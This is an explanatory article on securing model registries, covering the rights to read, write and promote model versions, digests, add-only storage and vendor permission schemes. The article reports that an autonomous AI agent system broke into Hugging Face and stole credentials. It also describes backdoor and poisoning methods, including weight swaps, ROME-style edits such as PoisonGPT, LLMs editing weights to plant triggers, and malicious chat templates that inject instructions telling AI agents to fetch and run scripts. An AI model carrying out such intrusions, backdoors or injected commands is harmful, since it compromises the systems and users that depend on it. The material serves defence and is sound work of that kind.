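# Controlling who can change and release trained models in a model registry

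## What a model registry does and why changing it is a release

A model registry lists the versions of an organisation's trained machine-learning models, with the location of each version's files and its status. Programs usually load a model by looking up a label such as "production" rather than naming a particular file, and they get whichever version the label points to at that moment. Moving the label to another version therefore changes the behaviour of every program that looks it up, without anyone editing those programs.

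Public hubs do a similar job for models that anyone may download. One of them, Hugging Face, holds more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). A company's private registry is usually far smaller, but its models go straight into the company's products.

### Weights, checkpoints and artefacts

A language model consists mostly of weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Training adjusts them step by step until the model's outputs come close to the examples in the training data. A long training run can crash or go wrong, so engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals and restart from the last good one if they have to.

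A company typically uses one of these checkpoints, often after further processing. A common step is quantisation, which converts the weights to low-precision integers so that the model runs faster and needs less computing power. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), treats a quantised model as a new artefact that needs its own record. This is sensible, because a team that tests only the original and ships the quantised copy has not tested the files it ships.

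A model artefact consists of the weights and the other files a program needs to use them. The configuration file describes how the parts of the model fit together, and the tokenizer cuts text into the pieces that the model processes. Chat models also need a chat template, which arranges the operator's instructions and the user's messages into a single text.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through the small text files stored beside a model's weights, such as chat templates, which can look like harmless settings. Publishers often sign only the weights or the packaged program, and people keep editing the templates afterwards. The attack fails when a defender signs the whole bundle and checks it at the time of use. Access control should therefore treat a change to the chat template as a change to the model.

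### The file store and the database

Registries usually keep weight files in bulk storage and descriptive data in a database. The descriptive data includes names, version numbers, test scores and the location of the weight files. MLflow's *Architecture Overview*, the design document of a popular open-source registry, explains that weight files are too large for the database and that programs read them less often than the descriptive data, so they suit cheap bulk storage such as Amazon S3.

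Each time a team registers a model under an existing name, MLflow gives it the next version number. Teams can attach tags to a version, such as one noting that its checks are pending. They can also give it an alias, a movable label that points to one version. MLflow's documentation suggests that production systems load the model by its alias, so a team can switch them to another version by reassigning the alias.

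The file store generally has its own permissions, separate from those of the database. Engineers who can write to the file store directly can therefore replace a version's files without changing its database entry.

### The life of a model version

Suppose a firm uses a language model to answer customers' questions. Version 41 is in production, which means the alias "production" points to it. Version 42 has finished training and is waiting for approval.

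Version 42 began as the final checkpoint of a training run. The training job copied the weights, configuration, tokenizer and chat template to the file store and registered them under the model's name. The registry assigned the number 42, and the job tagged the version as pending validation. Customers saw no change because the alias still pointed to an earlier version.

Next, a test program evaluates version 42. It loads the version by its number, asks it a few thousand past questions and records the scores beside the version in the database. If the scores are good enough, someone with the authority approves version 42 and promotes it. Promotion means giving a version a status that lets production systems load it. At this firm, that means moving the alias from 41 to 42, which changes one field in a database. The next server to start looks up "production", receives the location of version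 42's files, downloads them and begins to answer customers. Servers that are already running keep version 41 in memory until they restart or reload. The firm keeps the old files so that it can move the alias back if version 42 has problems.

The registry field that triggers deployment differs between products. In SageMaker, the machine-learning service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), it is the approval status. AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* explains that when teams use Amazon's ready-made project templates, changing a version from "PendingManualApproval" to "Approved" starts an automated deployment, so approving a version also promotes it. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker model registry now supports rollback of deployed models* (2021) describes a feature that uses the same field to undo a release. Changing the deployed version to "Rejected" makes the deployment pipeline return to the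 most recent earlier version that was approved.

Snowflake, a cloud data company, offers several arrangements, the simplest of which is to treat a model's default version as the production version. Every model must have a default version, and the first version registered becomes the default automatically, so a team using this arrangement promotes its first version to production just by registering it. To avoid this, Snowflake suggests registering a dummy first version that only returns an error.

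### Training as a software build

Software engineers follow a settled sequence to get a program to its users. Developers write source code and keep it in a repository. A build system combines the source code with its dependencies (packages from elsewhere) into a package that a computer can run. The build system or the publisher signs the package so recipients can check where it came from and whether anyone has changed it since. The package then goes to a package registry, and deployment puts it on the machines that run it. Most large organisations automate the sequence in a pipeline, a predefined series of steps that builds, tests and releases the software.

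In a 2023 blog post, Google proposed treating AI models in the same way, with training as a "build" and training data as a "dependency". Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison, treating the training framework, the code that defines the model's architecture and the datasets together as the "sources" and "dependencies" of the build, and the trained model as the package. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sources from dependencies more clearly, matching training code to source code and training data to some of the dependencies.

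| Step | Ordinary software | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Program code | Code for training and for the model's architecture |
| Dependencies | Libraries from elsewhere | Datasets, training framework, earlier models |
| Build | Compiling and packaging | Training |
| Package | Executable program | Model artefact |
| Registry | Package registry | Model registry or public hub |
| Deployment | Installing the program on servers | Loading the artefact into a serving system |

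Distinguishing training data from source matters in practice. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a security specification that grew out of Google's internal rules, defines source as something that people wrote or reviewed directly. Training code can meet that definition, but a dataset of billions of documents cannot, because nobody has read it. A firm that classifies its data as source may therefore assume a review that never took place. The comparison between training a model and building software is inexact in other ways too, partly because few training runs follow a complete script from start to finish.

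SLSA defines publishing a package as associating an artefact with a name so that people who look up the name receive that artefact. Publication need not be public, so a release to internal testers counts. When a firm moves the name "production" from version 41 to version 42 in its model registry, it is publishing version 42 under that name. The move is therefore a release, even though nobody has written code or installed a program.

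SLSA's definition of a registry covers anyone who can change what users will accept under a given name, not just the registry software. If users accept only packages signed with a certain key, control depends on access to that key. At the firm, a list of users with a "promote" button would miss most of the people who have this power. They include those who can move the alias, the database administrators, anyone who can write to the file store and anyone who can point the serving system at a different registry.

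### Programs that nobody can read

Chaudhuri and colleagues regard models as programs. A model file resembles bytecode, the compact instructions that some programming languages run through an interpreter, because another program reads it to produce behaviour. A skilled engineer can take an ordinary program apart and work out what it does, but a model has too many weights for anyone to predict its behaviour from them. Tests cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Google made the same point in 2025, describing models as an "uninspectable collection of weights".

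Software security relies heavily on reviewing code changes, a safeguard that is lost with model weights. One of SLSA's principles is to trust code, not individuals, because code is static and can be analysed. A reviewer comparing two versions of a program can see which lines changed and ask why. Comparing the weights of versions 41 and 42 of a model may show billions of different numbers, and a malicious change would look like all the others.

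Approval of version 42 therefore depends on indirect evidence, namely how the firm produced the files and how the model performed in tests. Both kinds of evidence apply only to those files. If someone swaps the files afterwards, the test scores in the database will still be those of the earlier model.

### Digests, signatures and service accounts

A digest ties evidence to a file. It is a short, fixed-length value that a hash function computes from the file's contents, and it changes if even one weight changes. The common function SHA-256 produces 64 characters for a file of any size, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest. Google records a SHA-256 digest for each of its models, according to Chaudhuri and colleagues. An artefact has many files, so a manifest lists each file with its digest. A bare digest is weak because an intruder who can replace the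 file may also be able to replace the digest beside it.

To sign a manifest digitally, the signer uses a private key to compute a value from it. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key approved the manifest and that nobody has altered it since. Whatever the signature format, a valid signature is no evidence that the model is safe or that the signer was honest. A signature also has no effect until somebody checks it. The chip maker NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that enforcing such checks when a serving system downloads a model was still manual work.

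The signer is often a program. A program can have its own identity, called a service account, and an administrator can give that account rights as they would an employee. The firm might run its training job, tests and serving system under separate service accounts, each with only the rights it needs. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe how Google is starting to use signed records that bind a model to the service account that trained it, so that an insider cannot overwrite the weights without detection.

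### Integrity, confidentiality and the three rights

All of these tools serve integrity, which means that nobody has changed the data without authorisation. Confidentiality means secrecy. If a thief copies the weights of version 41, that breaches confidentiality and the firm may lose an expensive asset, but its customers still get version 41's answers. An employee who secretly overwrites those weights breaches integrity, and customers get something else even though nothing has leaked. Publishers of open models also need integrity, although their weights are public. Meiklejohn and colleagues define it for them as assurance that the models on a hub are the ones their owners meant to publish.

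The rights of people and programs over a registry follow the same division. A read right lets its holder fetch a version's files or run the model, and mainly affects confidentiality. Snowflake splits this right in two, so a role with the lesser privilege can get predictions without access to the weights. A write right lets its holder add new versions and, in many set-ups, alter or delete existing ones. A promotion right lets its holder decide which version production systems load, by moving an alias or changing a status. Write and promotion rights both affect integrity.

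Restricting the promotion right protects customers only if nobody can alter a version's files after its approval, or if the serving system checks the files against a trusted digest before loading them. A researcher at the firm who has the write right but not the promotion right can register a version 43 without affecting customers, because the alias still points to version 41. If the write right extends to existing files, however, the same researcher can replace the weights of version 41. The alias has not moved and the database still shows version 41 as approved, but every server that restarts will load the new weights.

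## What an attacker can do with write access

An attacker could change what the firm's customers get by overwriting the weights of version 41, editing a small share of them, moving the "production" alias, or altering one of the small files stored with the weights. These changes need different rights and leave different traces.

The attacker may be an employee who already has write access or an outsider who has stolen credentials. In July 2026, an intruder stole credentials from Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder, an autonomous AI agent system, used a malicious dataset to run code on a machine that processed data for the hub, then collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters. Fortune (2026) identified the agents as OpenAI models. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models. Dubach, in *The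 OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions that finding no unauthorised change does not prove that the intruder lacked write access. After such an intrusion, a company needs a way to check whether its stored files have changed.

### Four kinds of change

| Change | Right needed | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole model | Write right over existing files | New digests for the weight files |
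| Editing some weights | Write right over existing files, and usually the read right | New digest for the edited file, but test scores may hardly move |
| Moving the production alias | Promotion right | An entry in the registry's log, if it keeps one; all digests stay the same |
| Changing the chat template | Write right over existing files | New digest for the file that holds the template, and a visible difference in its text |

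An attacker can replace the whole model by training or obtaining another one and copying its files over those of version 41. If the new model has the same architecture and tokenizer, the attacker only needs to replace the weights. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe an equivalent attack on ordinary software, in which an engineer secretly replaces a new version of an operating system with one that has a backdoor, and the company ships it to customers.

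Version 42 may be an easier target than version 41. If the attacker swaps its files after the test program has finished and before anyone promotes it, the firm will release the attacker's model through its own procedure. The registry's log will show an ordinary approval by an authorised person. The file store may have logged which account wrote the files and when, but that helps only if somebody checks. The digests will reveal the swap only if the firm recorded them when it ran the tests.

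An attacker who edits some of the weights usually downloads the original file first, so read access also matters. The edited file can keep the original's name and exact size.

An attacker can move the alias without access to the files. They could point "production" at version 42 before its tests have finished, or back at an old version that the firm withdrew because of a fault. Every file would still match its digest, so checking the files would not reveal the change. The registry would show the alias pointing to the wrong version, and a log may name the account that moved it. A database administrator who edits the field directly might leave no log entry. Someone with both the promotion right and the right to add versions could register a malicious model as version 43 and move the alias to it, without overwriting anything.

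A change to the chat template affects every conversation. A conference talk for OWASP (2026), a non-profit organisation that works on software security, described the template as a program that runs each time someone uses the model. The speakers said that a few added lines could plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. When the trigger appears, the altered template adds the attacker's instructions to the text that the model receives, without changing the model's weights.

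A reviewer can read a chat template, so a change to it is easier to understand afterwards than a change to the weights. Hugging Face also keeps a history of each repository, in which every change has its own identifier. In the history of LMSYS's *vicuna-7b-v1.5*, an open chat model, one account added a chat template on 12 March and another removed it the next day.

Most template changes are harmless. In *Why were the quants updated 3 hours ago?*, a discussion on Hugging Face, users traced a new upload of some model files to a fix for a small bug in the template. One of them asked publishers to give the date and reason for every such upload. Because templates often change for good reasons, a change after publication is weak evidence of an attack, and someone has to read the change to judge it.

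Configuration files can be even more dangerous. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model that the security company JFrog found in November 2026. The model's configuration file directed the loader to the attacker's code. If a user had allowed the loader to run code from the repository, it ran the attacker's code before reading any weights.

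### PoisonGPT and later weight edits

The best-known demonstration of a targeted weight edit is *PoisonGPT* (Huynh and Hardouin, 2023). Huynh and Hardouin edited GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI, to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. They used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which had been published as a way to change single facts in a model.

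ROME treats one of the model's weight matrices as a store of facts. When a text mentions a subject, the model's internal representation of that subject retrieves associated information from the matrix. ROME changes the matrix W by adding the product of one column of numbers, u, and one row, vᵀ:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

For any internal representation x, the matrix now produces Wx + u(vᵀx). The method computes u so that the added term pushes the model towards the new answer. It computes v so that vᵀx is large for the chosen subject and close to zero for most others. Questions about most other subjects therefore get almost the same answers as before.

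Huynh and Hardouin compared the two models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and found a difference in accuracy of only 0.1%. The test is narrow because ToxiGen has nothing to do with the Moon landing, but it shows that the edit did little damage elsewhere. A single question about the landing would have exposed the edit, but a tester would have had to think of asking it.

Huynh and Hardouin uploaded PoisonGPT without write access to anyone else's files. They used the name "EleuterAI", without the "h", and relied on users to miss the difference. They noted that only EleutherAI's administrators could upload under the real name. Their page said it was not the real EleutherAI, according to the AI Incident Database, but did not mention the false answer. An employee with write access to version 41 would not need a misleading name, because the firm's servers already load whatever is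 stored there.

Later researchers made such edits more precise and extended them from false facts to backdoors. *Stealth edits to large language models* (2024) described edits meant to change the output for a single prompt and leave all other outputs unchanged. By 2026, language models could do the editing themselves. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), Wang, Lu and Li assumed an attacker with write access to a trained model before its deployment, and asked five general-purpose language models to edit the weights. GPT-6 Astra changed 0.02% of the weights in one target, a small language model that sorts news articles into four categories. The edited model gave the attacker's chosen category for every test article that contained the trigger, while its accuracy on ordinary articles fell from 94.79% to 94.50%. GPT-6 Astra was the only one of the five editors to succeed on all three target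 models.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, obtained similar results with a cheaper editor, DeepSeek Flash, in 18 sessions on three language models, at an average cost of $1.74 per session. The trigger worked in 99.2% of cases on average, and scores for general ability stayed within 1.7 points of the originals. Liu and colleagues also warn against relying on overall accuracy, because an edit can increase one kind of error and reduce another so that the changes cancel out.

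Both experiments used small models, with at most three billion weights, and simple classification tasks, so it is unclear how well the same approach would work on a much larger model that writes long answers or uses tools. For the firm's purposes, they still show that an attacker with write access no longer needs much skill or money to make an edit that ordinary tests will miss.

### How easily developers can detect tampering

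In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider poisoned training data the main danger and give direct tampering with weights a lower priority because it is relatively easy to detect. Their two examples are pruning and noising. Pruning sets weights to zero, which leaves an obvious pattern. Noising adds random numbers to the weights, which sharply raises the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Developers routinely save checkpoints during training and record the loss for each, so a sudden rise would stand out.

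In a model swap, an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the legitimate one. A well-made substitute can be as capable as the original, so its loss and test scores may look normal. Banerjee and Aarne recommend comparing digests of the weights, signing checkpoints and verifying where the model came from at each stage of development.

Pruning a model's weights or adding noise to them is crude sabotage that makes the model worse at everything, and the loss measures that damage. A targeted edit can do far less general damage, so the loss is less likely to reveal it. *BadEdit* (2024), an early study of backdoors made by editing weights, compared a targeted edit with cruder methods that used the same 15 examples. Two of the cruder methods cut GPT-J's performance on one test of factual knowledge by 85% and 87%, while the targeted edit cut it by less than 1%.

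Liu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, and found that it rose by 0.43% in their experiment. That corresponds to a small increase in the loss, about 0.004. They also cite earlier work in which a few factual edits ruined a model's perplexity, but an attacker can measure the damage before uploading the file and discard any edits that fail.

A very careful developer might still notice a rise of 0.004 in the loss. The same weights give practically the same loss on the same data, so any clear difference would be suspicious. To find it, the developer would have to run the stored model again and compare its loss with the one logged for the checkpoint. Anyone with a trusted record of the checkpoint could compare digests instead, which takes far less computing.

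Targeted edits therefore belong with model swaps. Like noising, they change the weights directly, but they can pass the same tests as a competent substitute. Elsewhere in their report, Banerjee and Aarne doubt that testing a model's answers will uncover backdoors. Their conclusion about what to protect still holds despite this objection and becomes more important, because checking digests detects a targeted edit as readily as a swap.

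Banerjee and Aarne propose checking periodically that the model in use matches a reference digest. They also want several people to authorise each deployment, with a log of who approved it, what tests were run and how the model should behave. They acknowledge that the weights change constantly during training, so there is no stable digest to compare with until the firm saves a checkpoint. Their concern about swaps also covers the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, since a malicious one could contain the trigger for a backdoor.

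Someone who downloads a model from an unknown publisher has no trusted digest to check it against and may have to look for signs of editing in the weights. Early detectors worked only if the user specified which fact to check. The classifiers in *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) could reliably detect whether someone had edited a given fact, but the study left open how to detect whether a model had been edited at all.

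In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) needed less information. They trained a model on 600 examples of edited matrices to work out the inserted answer from the weights alone. It was right 97.6% of the time for ROME edits to GPT-J, the combination used in PoisonGPT.

They also found a way to undo many edits. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple matrices, each the product of a column and a row, ordered from largest to smallest. An edit strong enough to change the model's answer tends to appear among the largest of these terms, so removing them can remove the edit. After the 14 largest terms were removed, GPT-J gave its original answer in 80% of cases and the false answer in about 2%. The best rates for restoring the original answer were 94% for the older GPT2-XL and 63% for the newer Qwen2.5.

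The same procedure gives a rough test for tampering. When Youssef and colleagues removed more and more of the largest terms, an edited GPT-J changed its output more often than an unedited one. The gap was narrower for Llama 3. Their experiments used published methods for inserting facts, and an edit designed to pass this test would be harder to find. This kind of analysis is useful when there is no original to compare with. A firm that recorded the digest of version 41 at approval can compare digests instead, which is much simpler and more certain.

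### The November 2026 scan of Hugging Face

On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the scan found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. The number of users may be lower, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. The scan looked for malicious chat templates and data hidden in model files. It could not detect false facts or backdoors in a model's weights, so its results can't be used to estimate how common those are.

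All five were in GGUF, a format popular with people who run models on their own computers. A GGUF file contains both the weights and the chat template. Programs that load it ignore anything after the end of the weights, so an attacker can hide other data there. The more widely used Safetensors format prevents this because its loader rejects files that contain unexplained data. But Safetensors models usually keep their chat template in a separate file, which an attacker can alter just as easily.

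Two accounts published the five models. One, timdedid, uploaded three with a template that checked the user's message for a common phrase. If the phrase appeared, the template added a false instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script.

The other account, Mir2k, changed its models after publishing them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The account created its repositories on 22 November and uploaded two models with harmless templates. Each file already had a program hidden after the weights that could give the attacker control of a Windows computer. On 26 November the account replaced both templates with ones that made the models begin every answer with a command. If the user ran the command, it would extract and start the hidden program. These two models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. Copies downloaded before 26 November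 contained the hidden program but not the template that produced the command.

Tighter control of write access would not have stopped the Mir2k account, because the attacker behind it owned the repositories and was authorised to change them. Even if Hugging Face had required stronger passwords and a second person's approval for every upload, the attacker could have met both requirements.

A fixed digest would have blocked the later change. Suppose the firm had downloaded one of the models on 25 November, approved it and recorded the file's digest. Two days later, the file under that name had the new template and therefore a different digest. A server that loaded only the approved file would have rejected it, but one that fetched the latest file would have loaded it. With a Safetensors model, the firm would have needed a manifest covering both the template and the weights.

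The hidden program was already in the 25 November file when the firm approved the model, so a matching digest would only have confirmed that the program was still there. A firm that first downloaded the model on 27 November could have approved the malicious template too. Somebody has to inspect the template and check for hidden data before recording the digest, and ThreatRoundup suggests doing this before a model enters a company's internal registry. It also suggests supplying a reviewed template separately, so that the software running the model does not use the one in the model file.

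Digests also help to find copies of a known malicious file. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but that one of the timdedid models was still available from Ollama, another service for downloading models. Cornelißen identified the model without downloading it, by requesting its manifest, which contained the SHA-256 digest that Malspark had published. The model's Ollama page showed 173 downloads.

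## Separating the rights to read, write and promote

An intruder who takes over an account at the firm gets that account's rights. The firm can limit the damage by giving each person and program only the rights their work requires. Official standards recommend this principle, which is called least privilege. The table below applies it to the firm's registry. It splits the right to read into reading the weights and running the model, and the right to write into adding versions and changing existing ones.

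| Person or program | Read the weights | Run the model | Add a version | Overwrite or delete a version | Move the production alias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers | Yes | Yes | Only through the training job | No | No |
| Evaluators | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Training job | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Promotion pipeline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Serving systems | Approved versions only | Approved versions only | No | No | No |
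| Administrators | No | No | No | Delete only, with a second person's approval | Emergencies only, with a second person's approval |
| Auditors | No | No | No | No | No |

Trainers can read and run models because they need to start new training runs from old checkpoints and investigate faults. They can add versions only through the training job, not by uploading files from a laptop, so every version comes from a logged run. They can't overwrite versions, because one of them could then replace version 42 after it was tested. They also can't move the alias, because they could then release their own work without anyone else checking it.

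To test a model, evaluators need only its answers, which they get by sending questions to a test server. The server has its own service account and can read versions awaiting approval. An evaluator who could add or change versions, or move the alias, could release a different model from the one tested. Evaluators also need to record test scores in the database. Trainers should not have that right, because they could raise their own models' scores.

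The training job reads the checkpoint it starts from, runs the model to measure its loss and registers the result. It can overwrite temporary checkpoints in its own working folder, but not a registered version. Trainers write the code that the job runs, so they can in practice use any right the job has. The job, like the trainers, therefore cannot move the alias.

The promotion pipeline reads the files to compute their digests and look for hidden data, and runs the model briefly to check that it starts. Then it moves the alias, which normally only the pipeline does at this firm. The pipeline cannot add or change versions, so an intruder who took it over could release only a model already in the registry.

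Serving systems need to load approved weights to answer customers, but they don't need unapproved versions. They are exposed to attack because they accept text from the public. An intruder who broke into one could steal the weights or change that server's answers. If the server had no right to write or promote models, the intruder could not change what the other servers load.

Administrators manage accounts and permissions, which does not require reading, running or adding models. Someone must be able to delete old versions when storage fills up, and to move the alias if the pipeline breaks while a harmful model is in production. Both actions need a second person. The "No" entries for administrators are weaker than the others because administrators can usually grant themselves the rights they lack. The firm should therefore keep the log of permission changes where administrators cannot edit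 it.

Auditors read that log, the list of versions and their digests, and the permissions. They need none of the five rights in the table, and an auditor who could change or promote models would be checking their own actions.

### Add-only versions

In an add-only registry, people and programs can add versions but cannot change existing ones. If a trainer finds a mistake in version 42's chat template, the corrected artefact becomes version 43 and goes through the tests again. The scores recorded for version 42 therefore always describe the files stored under that number. Rollback also depends on this rule, because a firm that moves the alias back to version 41 expects the files that worked before.

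Saving a new version instead of overwriting the old one uses more storage, because every small correction produces another full copy unless the store can share unchanged files between versions. Snowflake advises customers to keep earlier production versions for rollback and to decide how many to keep and for how long. Running a registry therefore normally involves deleting old versions, but it need not involve overwriting them.

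Version numbers alone do not make model files add-only. Amazon S3, for example, uses the same basic permission for creating a file and replacing one. AWS's *Patterns for multi-account, hub-and-spoke Amazon SageMaker model registry* includes a sample policy that lets the data scientists' account read and write model files in a central store, so the account could replace an approved file as well as add a new one.

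AWS recommends that pipelines give every stored file a unique name. It also suggests turning on versioning in S3, which keeps the old copy when someone replaces a file. Both measures work well against accidents, but an attacker can reuse an existing name, and a program that requests the file by name alone will get the newest copy. The firm could restore the old copy only after noticing the change.

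A stronger measure is an immutability policy, which blocks changes to the stored files it covers. Orca Security, a cloud security company, recommends such policies for important scripts in Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning. They also suit weight files.

SageMaker can also lock a version's entry in the registry. In AWS's *Automatically register SageMaker AI models with SageMaker Model Registry*, an administrator labels the entry "locked" and adds a policy that denies updates to entries with that label. The lock can take up to 15 minutes to take effect, and it does not cover the weight files in S3. The example policies give the MLflow server's service account permission to write to any S3 bucket in the AWS account and to add tags to any model. To make the lock hold against an intruder on that server, an administrator also has to narrow those permissions.

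### Running a model without its files

A person can use a model without receiving its weights. A server loads the weights from the file store into memory, takes a question and returns an answer. The user needs permission to contact the server, but doesn't need access to the file store.

Snowflake has two read privileges for models. The lesser one, USAGE, lets a role list a model's versions and get predictions from Snowflake's own computing clusters. The other, READ, gives access to the model's files and lets the role run the model in Snowflake's container service. AWS describes an arrangement similar to USAGE for production, in which applications send requests to an interface in front of the model.

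Separating these rights also hinders targeted weight edits, because they usually start from a copy of the original file. Someone who can only run the model may still collect many of its answers and use them to train an imitation, so the firm should limit and log requests.

Weights & Biases (W&B), a company that makes tools for machine-learning teams, divides the right to read differently. According to W&B's *Configure registry access*, a Restricted Viewer can see the details of a version but cannot download or use its files, while a Viewer can also download and use them. The Restricted Viewer role would suit the firm's auditors. Evaluators could have it too, with separate permission to use the test server.

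### Who can move the production label

W&B controls promotion with protected aliases. A user with the Member role can add versions and move ordinary aliases. Once an administrator has protected an alias such as "production", only users and service accounts with the Admin role can attach it to a version or remove it, according to W&B's *Reference an artifact version with aliases*. Members also cannot remove a version that has a protected alias from the registry or delete the collection that contains it.

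An administrator has to set up this protection in the registry's settings. Until then, a Member can create an ordinary alias called "production" and move it freely. W&B automatically moves the alias "latest" to the newest version, so if the firm's servers loaded "latest", anyone who added a version would also be promoting it.

The W&B roles do not exactly match the firm's table. The promotion pipeline would need the Admin role, which would also let it add users and change their roles. Service accounts cannot have a viewer role, so a serving system that used a service account would have at least the Member role and could add versions or remove unprotected ones. The firm could avoid giving serving systems this access by having the pipeline copy approved models to a separate store for them.

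W&B leaves administrators to assign roles and check how they combine. According to W&B, a user has the highest role that applies to them, so someone listed as a Viewer is in effect an Admin if their team has the Admin role in that registry. But service accounts do not inherit higher rights from their teams.

Snowflake's OWNERSHIP privilege combines rights that the firm's table separates. A model's owner can manage its versions, read its files and change its descriptive data. Only one role can own a model, but many people can hold that role. In Snowflake's simpler arrangements, the owner also chooses the production version, so trainers who own a model can promote their own work. Evaluators with only USAGE could not attach scores to a version, so the firm would have to record the scores in a separate table.

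Snowflake suggests using a tag when an organisation wants someone other than the model's owner to promote models. The production team creates a tag called "live_version", whose value is the name of a version, and production programs read the tag before they call the model. An administrator has to give the production team's role the right to apply tags across the whole Snowflake account. The owner no longer chooses which version production uses, but still manages the versions and could interfere with the one that the tag names.

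SageMaker lets administrators attach conditions to individual changes. AWS's *Staging Construct for your Model Lifecycle* gives the example of stopping data scientists from moving a model from "Development" to "Production", and SageMaker keeps a history of such moves. Administrators have to write the policies themselves and can easily leave a gap. For example, a sample policy from AWS denies any update that sets a model's stage to "production" but does not cover the separate approval status. In Amazon's ready-made project templates, the approval status triggers deployment, so a firm using those templates could not rely on this policy alone to control deployment.

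Red Hat's OpenShift AI, a platform for developing and running models, has much coarser permissions. Red Hat's *Managing model registry permissions* describes a single level of access, which lets users register, edit, deploy and delete models in a registry. Administrators can give this access to individual users, groups or all the service accounts in a project, but these settings offer no view-only role for an auditor. Cloudera's *Role-based authorization* says that ordinary users of its registry can also create, change and delete models.

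### Separate stores for development and production

A company with coarse permissions can still separate some of these rights by running two registries. In OpenShift AI, each registry has its own list of users, so the company could give trainers access to a development registry and give the promotion pipeline access to a production one. But any serving system with access to the production registry could also edit and delete models there.

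Snowflake supports a similar separation within one database. Trainers keep their models in a development schema, which is a section of the database with its own permissions, and an authorised role copies approved versions to a production schema. Trainers can then change or delete the originals without affecting customers. The copies get new version numbers. In Snowflake's example, development version V12 becomes production version V1, and V24 later becomes V2, so the firm should record which development version each copy came from.

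Snowflake's example gives the role that copies models all the rights of both the development owner and the production role. The promotion pipeline would need fewer rights, since READ is enough on the development side.

Separate AWS accounts provide a stronger boundary. An AWS account is an environment with its own users, storage and permissions, and a program in one account can reach files in another only if administrators permit it. In AWS's *Build a cross-account MLOps workflow using the Amazon SageMaker model registry*, data scientists train models in one account and register them in a shared account. An authorized person approves each version, and a pipeline in a deployment account then releases it for testing and production.

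The deployment account can only read the shared files, which matches the firm's table, but the data science account can also write to them. Unless the store prevents overwriting, a trainer could therefore replace version 42's files after approval, even though the production servers run in another account.

The hub-and-spoke design from AWS can avoid this problem. In the push-based approach, data scientists write to the central registry directly, which is simpler to set up and operate. In the pull-based approach, they register models in their own account. A notification then goes to the central account, where a program reads the new entry and copies it. The data scientists have no access to the central registry.

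Copying only the registry entry into the central account does not protect the weights. AWS also permits a set-up in which the central account reads the model files from the data science account at deployment. Trainers could still change those files after approval, so the firm should copy the complete artefact into the central account and test the copy.

In another design from AWS, a model is automatically copied into the central registry when a data scientist approves it in the development registry. This is reasonable if the firm treats the copy as a candidate for testing, but if the firm treated it as a release, the data scientist would in effect have the right to promote models.

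Separate accounts take more work to maintain than W&B's roles. Administrators have to write policies for the registry, the file store and the encryption keys, and one overly broad policy can give trainers access to production again. Anyone who administers all the accounts can still bypass the separation.

### Writing to the file store directly

Registry permissions don't help if people can reach the underlying files another way. Orca Security tested this in Azure Machine Learning by creating a user with access only to the service's storage account. The user could change stored scripts, which then ran with the service's own rights. In one test, the machine that ran the code belonged to someone with full control of the company's Azure subscription, and the test user obtained the same control.

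Microsoft told Orca that this was intended behaviour, because it treats access to the storage account as equivalent to access to the machines that run the jobs. It updated its documentation to make this clear and changed the service so that scheduled jobs run from a snapshot of the code, which later changes to the stored scripts do not affect. Under Microsoft's policy, administrators have to consider everyone who can write to the storage account, as well as the registry's listed users.

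A serving system can detect tampering by checking files before it loads them. In May 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026) disclosed two faults in such checks in the SageMaker Python SDK, a library for training and deploying models. The library used a secret key to compute a code for each model so that servers could detect changed files, but anyone with permission to view the model's description could also see the key. Someone who also had write access to the files could replace the model and compute a valid code for the replacement. The second fault was that one kind of model server loaded files without any check.

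In both cases, an attacker with the necessary rights could run code on the servers. AWS fixed the library, but models built with the old versions may still expose their keys until their owners rebuild them. In September 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-83551* (2026) reported another exposed key in the definitions of SageMaker pipelines. The current version of the library uses digital signatures instead and stores only the public key.

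The firm's auditors need to view model descriptions, and companies often give many other people the same right because it looks harmless. Both bulletins show that this right can be dangerous when combined with write access, so administrators should keep secrets out of descriptions.

Tampering can also happen after a server has downloaded the files. According to Rapid7, a security company, versions of MLflow before 3.11.0 created temporary folders that other users of the same system could write to, which let those users alter a model before MLflow loaded it. The risk was greatest where several machines shared a drive.

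### Flaws in the registry software

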